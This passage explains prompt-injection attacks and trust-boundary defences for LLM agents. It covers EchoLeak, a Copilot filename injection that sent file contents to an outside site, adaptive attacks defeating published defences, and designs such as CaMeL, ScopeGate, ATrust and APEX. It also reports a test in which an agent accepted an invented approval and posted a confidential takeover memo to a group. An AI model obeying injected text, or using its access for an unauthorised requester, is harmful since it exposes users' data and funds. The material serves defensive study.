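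| A web request, log entry or error message | Is it safe to send out? | Information disclosure |
| A request to one of the agent's functions | May this caller use the function? | Spoofing |

Some of these would not count as trust boundaries under Shostack's 2008 definition, which requires a difference in privilege, because every part of the runtime has the full privileges of the user who started it. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to worry, since nothing inside the runtime would stop a fault from spreading.

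The audit covered 446 of the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published from January 31 to May 15, 2026, leaving out those whose faulty code could not be recovered. Of the 446, 12 were critical and 134 were high in severity. The most common fault was authorization bypass (77 advisories), followed by file paths that led outside the permitted folder (31) and command injection (30). Web programmers have dealt with all three for decades. But the counts are not evidence that prompt injection matters less, because the audit excluded failures that depend on the model's judgment.

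Zhang and colleagues then wrote detection rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, using the 229 advisories from before April, and tested the rules on the 217 later ones. With their standard rules, Semgrep detected 47 of the 217 and CodeQL detected 30. Adding the new rules raised those counts to 145 and 163. The scoring was generous because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the eventual fix changed.

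The rules also raise many false alarms. On the live OpenClaw code they produced 3,473 warnings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. One reviewer checked 50 of these warnings and found six correct, or 12 per cent. The study covers only OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues expect the five categories to fit other agents but have not yet tested this.

Some of the five questions are harder than others. Ordinary code can check whether a path stays inside a folder or whether a caller has permission, if someone has stated the policy. The rules did poorly on incomplete lists of forbidden items, because an incomplete list looks like a complete one. For the question of whether an email is safe to place among trusted instructions, no comparable test exists, because the answer depends on what the model will do with the email.

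### Does the boundary collapse or move?

In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that conventional software has clear trust boundaries but that "AI systems collapse these boundaries". It added that AI "dissolves the discrete trust zones" that the company had assumed in its development process.

NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* argued in 2023 that developers should treat all model output as potentially untrustworthy, because an attacker who gets text into the context window has significant influence over the output. It therefore recommended a trust boundary between the model's responses and whatever processes them. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, draws one boundary where outside content enters the context window and another where the model's output reaches any software that could execute it.

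Each side is partly right about the email assistant. Microsoft is right about the context window, because nothing in it reliably separates the user's question from the stranger's email. Outside the window, the application still selects which emails to copy in, and ordinary code still handles the model's calls to the send-mail tool. Whatever the model wrote, EchoLeak would have failed if ordinary software had not forwarded the image request to the attacker's server.

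Microsoft's more detailed guidance still treats boundaries as something teams can find and defend. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, its 2026 threat-modeling guidance for AI, calls the code that assembles the prompt "a first-class security boundary". It advises teams to map where untrusted data enters and to treat every place where that data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. It also advises against dismissing severe threats as unlikely, because a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day in a widely used product. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* acknowledges that data and control paths "blur" but tells teams to document their trust boundaries.

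Saying that the boundary "moves" is therefore more useful, since it shows an engineer where to put a check. The drawback is that a boundary around the model treats all of its output as suspect, including the reply the user asked for. Code at the boundary can detect that the assistant is about to forward an invoice to an accountant, but not whether the user or the invoice's sender prompted it to.

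Dehghantanha's survey contains a related tension. It puts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the trusted computing base along with the system prompt. But it also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" and tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Including such a model in the base is alarming if security depends on the model working correctly.

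The two statements are compatible if one concerns the model's weights and the other its output. Operators should stop anyone from altering the weights, and should still distrust what an unaltered model produces. Security also depends on the model more in some flows than in others. In the email assistant, code can restrict who receives messages even if the model misbehaves, so the model could stay outside the base for that purpose. Such code cannot guarantee that a summary is faithful to the emails, so a user who acts on the summary is relying on the model.

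### Who decides that a crossing is a vulnerability?

For Windows, Microsoft starts from a list of security boundaries. For AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injection by its consequences. An injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf is Critical if the user does not have to do anything, and Important if the user has to click. EchoLeak needed no click, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records it as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. (The record files it under command injection, the kind of comparison that David C warns against.)

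Microsoft does not consider getting a model to reveal its system prompt a vulnerability. This makes sense if developers follow NVIDIA's advice to assume that a determined attacker can read anything in the prompt template, and so never put passwords there.

But consequences do not settle every case. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes a flaw in a programming assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. The assistant's prompt included the names of files in the open folder, and Tenable found that the assistant could follow an instruction in a file name. In Tenable's test, the assistant ran a program that sent a file's contents to an outside website. The attack did not work every time, and the user had to approve some of the actions.

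GitHub, which Microsoft owns, directed Tenable to its usual reporting portal, but Tenable eventually submitted the report to Microsoft instead. On October 3, 2025, Microsoft replied that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability because it fitted the intended design of Workspace Trust, the editor's feature for marking a folder as trusted. Tenable reproduced the attack later that month, and Microsoft passed the information to its engineers, but according to Tenable's advisory there will be no fix.

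Data theft that needs some help from the user seems to fit Microsoft's Important category. Microsoft excluded it by placing the boundary around the folder, so nothing inside could cross a boundary once the user had trusted the folder. This has some logic, since a programmer who trusts a folder may well run the code in it. But programmers often download folders that strangers have contributed to, and agreeing to work on a stranger's files is different from agreeing to let a model treat the file names as instructions. OpenClaw's developers took a stricter view of a similar fault. When their agent copied the name of a working folder into its system prompt without cleaning it, they published a security advisory and changed the code.

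## How can a trust boundary hold when an agent reads untrusted text and uses tools?

Developers can try to enforce the boundary inside the model by training it to follow the user and ignore instructions in an email. They can also enforce it in the ordinary software around the model, which controls what the model reads and which tool calls run. An attacker can get past the model's training by finding the right wording, but getting past the software requires finding a case its rules don't cover.

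### Inside the model

Several defences from 2024 rely on the model itself to resist injected instructions. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can identify its source. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case that text has diverted the model from it. StruQ trains the model on examples of injected instructions so that it ignores them.

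Such defences did well on benchmarks. AgentDojo, the most common one, has 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as banking and travel, and 629 attacks. As few as 1 per cent of these attacks succeeded against agents that used spotlighting or sandwiching. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and a real attacker who fails can try again with different wording.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each defence. Attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences in their original evaluations, but exceeded 90 per cent for most of them in these tests. Spotlighting and sandwiching both failed against over 95 per cent of attacks. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Filters that scan text for injected instructions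 did little better, and even the most resistant of them, PIGuard, missed 71 per cent of attacks. Over 500 people also took part in an attack contest. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and in some cases let them see a filter's confidence scores. Their results therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

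Newer models resist prompt injection better, though the figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 99 per cent of the time, so some of the test situations seem to hold up however often the attacker tries.

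An agent's resistance to attack also depends on its setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8 per cent for one attempt and 78.6 per cent after 200. With extra safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent.

Results from later in 2026 are much better. ThreatCluster's *Claude Opus 5 Achieves 2% Success Rate Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports a 2 per cent attack success rate over 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per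 cent of direct injections but 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. The security company PromptArmor has since reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in its benchmark *FrontierBreach*.

A resistance of 97.13 per cent means that about one attack in 35 succeeds. The attacks in such tests may be stronger than most that a user will meet, but sending 35 emails costs almost nothing. For this reason, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts products that claim to stop 95 per cent of attacks, and calls that figure a failing grade in web security. Better models make successful attacks rarer, but an engineer cannot rely on them as a boundary when one successful attack would do severe damage.

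### Removing one of three ingredients

Willison argues that the only safe course for someone combining tools is to avoid having private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out at the same time. That combination made EchoLeak possible. His rule does not depend on the model resisting malicious instructions.

The email assistant has all three ingredients, since it reads the user's mail, strangers can write to it, and it can send messages. Removing the send-mail tool would not be enough, because data can also leave through an image address, as it did in EchoLeak. A safe version might load nothing from outside and draft replies for the user to send. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves. A single tool can also combine the three ingredients. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues that anyone can write, read private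 code, and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

The rule addresses data theft, but an agent that reads a stranger's text and can delete files may do serious harm without sending anything out. In Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel calls the rule a helpful heuristic and points to research in which attacks worked when only two of the three properties were present. Fogel also describes attacks that a list of approved commands made easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on it.

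Removing one of the three ingredients also takes away a feature the user may have wanted, such as sending mail. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is designed to keep all three and control how they combine.

### A plan that the email cannot change

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) works through a similar request. CaMeL would handle it as follows.

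1. A planning model reads the user's request and no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the text.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores it as a value for the program to use.
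4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came out of the email, so it inherits the email's label.
5. Before the program sends the message, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the arguments and their labels. If Bob's address is already a trusted contact, the message goes out. Otherwise the software can ask the user.

This puts a trust boundary between the email and the plan. An email that demands the user's passwords cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program has finished before anyone opens the email. (CaMeL's name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are labels on data, unlike Hardy's tokens, which authorise whoever holds them.)

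The first three steps resemble a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which he acknowledges had a gap. A malicious email could cause the second model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan would be unchanged, but the reminder would go to the attacker. The labels and the policy check are there to catch this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model with CaMeL's policies off, and that CaMeL blocked every attack with them on.

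Researchers have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo with several models. The table gives results from *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026), *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026). The *SecureClaw* comparison did not include an undefended agent.

| Test | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Lu, GPT-4o | 46.7% | 0% | 70.9% | 33.9% |
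| Zhang and Lu, Kimi-K2.5 | 8.3% | 0% | 90.1% | 43.5% |
| *Kairos* | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | – | 0% | – | 29.9% |

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but in these runs the agent also lost about half of its usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarised the original evaluation as showing comparable task performance. The later runs used other models and sometimes adapted versions of the software, which may explain part of the difference. The design itself also limits the agent, because the planning model must decide every step before it sees any of the data.

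### What gets past CaMeL

Some attacks still work because the user has asked for what the attacker wants. If the user tells the assistant to pay a bill and the attacker wrote the bill, the payment follows the user's plan. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case, and according to *The LLMbda Calculus*, three other systems that track information flow leave much the same cases unsolved. In another test, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, the planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, which gave the file's author control of the plan.

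The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no extra policies. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinating agent got the records from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent as part of a written request. One record contained an injected instruction. The coordinating and database agents treated it as untrusted data, but the notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

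A policy on outgoing email might not have helped, since the notification agent would probably have labelled the address as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

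Someone also has to write the policies. Willison worries about asking ordinary users to do this, and about users who get so many approval requests that they agree to all of them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that a CaMeL policy applies to one tool call at a time, so it cannot naturally express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". Their extension checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs.

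### Permission to use a tool is not permission for every action

Many developers use nothing like CaMeL and instead give the agent a list of tools and let it call them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, separates two questions that this arrangement treats as one: whether the agent may use a tool at all, and whether it may take this particular action with these arguments. For example, an assistant may be allowed to send mail but not to send the user's tax return to a stranger.

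Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer restrict which tools the agent has. By default, none of them checks each call's arguments against a policy and blocks calls that violate it. They typically check that the arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number has the same form as a merchant's. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A similar test of LlamaIndex gave the same result. Developers can add their own checks, so the finding applies only to agents without them.

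The proposed check, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools. It refuses a call unless all of these conditions hold:

- The tool is on the operator's list.
- Restricted arguments, such as the destination account, have approved values.
- Any amount of money is a valid number no higher than a set ceiling.
- An action that must not happen twice carries an identifier that exposes repeats.

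The system also refuses a tool call if the policy check produces an error. People or systems that the model cannot influence must set the policy, because an injected instruction could otherwise change both the policy and the call.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that spent 40 rounds trying to get past it and was given the reason for each refusal. It blocked none of ten legitimate calls. These are small tests, and the same person wrote the check and the attacks. An earlier version had a bug that let a special value meaning "not a number" pass the comparison with the spending ceiling. Boundary code can have bugs like any other code, but programmers can find and fix this kind.

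Such a check helps most with cheaper models. In a companion test of 27 models, those suited to high-volume use attempted the unauthorised action in 60 per cent of trials on average, compared with 19 per cent for flagship ones.

For the email assistant, ScopeGate's approved values would be a list of recipients. Approving values in advance works well for a payout account, which rarely changes, but less well for email, where a user may need to write to someone new every day. ScopeGate also doesn't check where an argument came from, so if an injected email made the assistant send a false message to a colleague on the list, ScopeGate would allow it.

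### When the task depends on a stranger's text

Fixed boundaries are a problem when the agent needs outside information to decide what to do next. A website may require it to enter a code just sent by email, or a project's instructions may specify which command to run. In both cases, the agent must follow an instruction in untrusted text to finish the task.

*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of agent tasks in online shopping, daily life and GitHub. In the paper's tests with GPT-4o, every defence made the agent much less useful. When Zhang and Lu ran the CaMeL defence on the benchmark with the same model, the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks, compared with 53 per cent without a defence.

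An alternative, ATrust, starts with only the user's request in its trusted set. After each tool call, a small language model divides the result into pieces and uses the current trusted set to mark each piece as related or unrelated to the task. The software condenses the related pieces and adds them to the trusted set, which guides the agent's next step. The small model judges relevance and does not try to recognise attacks, so it leaves out both harmless newsletters and injected commands if the task doesn't need them.

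| AgentDyn result | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, ATrust | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o, ATrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeding | 50.2% | 3.6% | 37.8% | 4.4% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 45.0% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 37.0% | 46.2% | 55.5% | 61.1% |

Widening the trusted set seems to improve security as well as usefulness. When Zhang and Lu kept the set limited to the user's request, the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from 3.6 to 14.0 per cent. The small model apparently judges relevance better when it has information about what has already happened.

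An adjustable boundary gives weaker assurance than a fixed one. In CaMeL, the wording of an email cannot change the plan, because the planning model never reads it. In ATrust, a language model reads the attacker's text and decides whether to trust it, so persuasive wording can influence the decision. An early mistake could also lead to later ones, because each piece of text the model admits helps determine what it admits next.

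The tests support this. An automated method for refining attacks raised the success rate against ATrust from 3.6 to 8.3 per cent, and text that described itself as trustworthy raised it to 12.1 per cent. Both rates are far below the 50.2 per cent for an undefended agent. But the attackers that broke the twelve earlier defences worked much harder, and these two attacks don't show how ATrust would do against them.

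*APEX* (2026) tries to keep the agent flexible while keeping the boundary fixed. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the software turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each argument may come from. For example, the contract might let the agent send one reminder to the address in a certain email. The agent fills in the address when it reads that email, but no email can add a second message or another source. Attacks succeeded 0.56 per cent of the time on one of six benchmarks and never on the other five.

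The guarantee depends on the contract matching what the user meant, and on a model choosing correctly when several values would fit. It does not cover harm that the contract permits. For example, if the user authorises a reply based on an email thread, someone in the thread can still influence what the reply says.

The email assistant could sensibly use something like ATrust to decide which outside text may inform an answer, while keeping fixed checks on sending mail or spending money. Mistakes about relevance would then lead to a bad summary more often than to lost money.

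### Two attacks on working applications

Most of these results come from tasks and tools that researchers built for testing. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests ten independently developed open-source applications, including an email agent, a trading agent and a banking assistant, in 46 attack scenarios. The applications run locally, with simulated versions of some outside services. An attack counts as successful only if the application's records show that the harm occurred, regardless of what the agent or the attacking software reports.

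The two runs described so far both used an automated attacker called Promptfoo. In the first, the attacker posed as a colleague and spent ten messages trying to get a password-like key from Letta Code, a coding agent. The agent refused every time. It agreed to run a connection test, though, and the attacker used the error message as another excuse to ask for the key.

The second run took place in Clawith, an office platform where an agent called Morty serves a shared group. Another agent, Meeseeks, held a management-only memo about a company takeover. Promptfoo, acting as an ordinary member called Alice, asked Morty for the figures, and Morty refused. In the fourth message, Alice claimed that the project lead had approved the request and supplied a quotation. Morty accepted this without checking. In the fifth, Alice told Morty to ask Meeseeks directly, and Morty posted the bid ceiling, the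 contact and the deadline to the group.

Two runs are too few to show how often such attacks succeed, and the agents used GLM models, which are not the most resistant available. But the Clawith run shows how a boundary can fail without any hidden text. Morty was a confused deputy: it used its own access to Meeseeks on behalf of someone who had none. Its message left out Alice's name and the earlier refusals, so Meeseeks could not identify the original requester. If the platform had attached that requester's identity to every message between agents and checked it against the memo's restriction, the invented approval would have made no difference.
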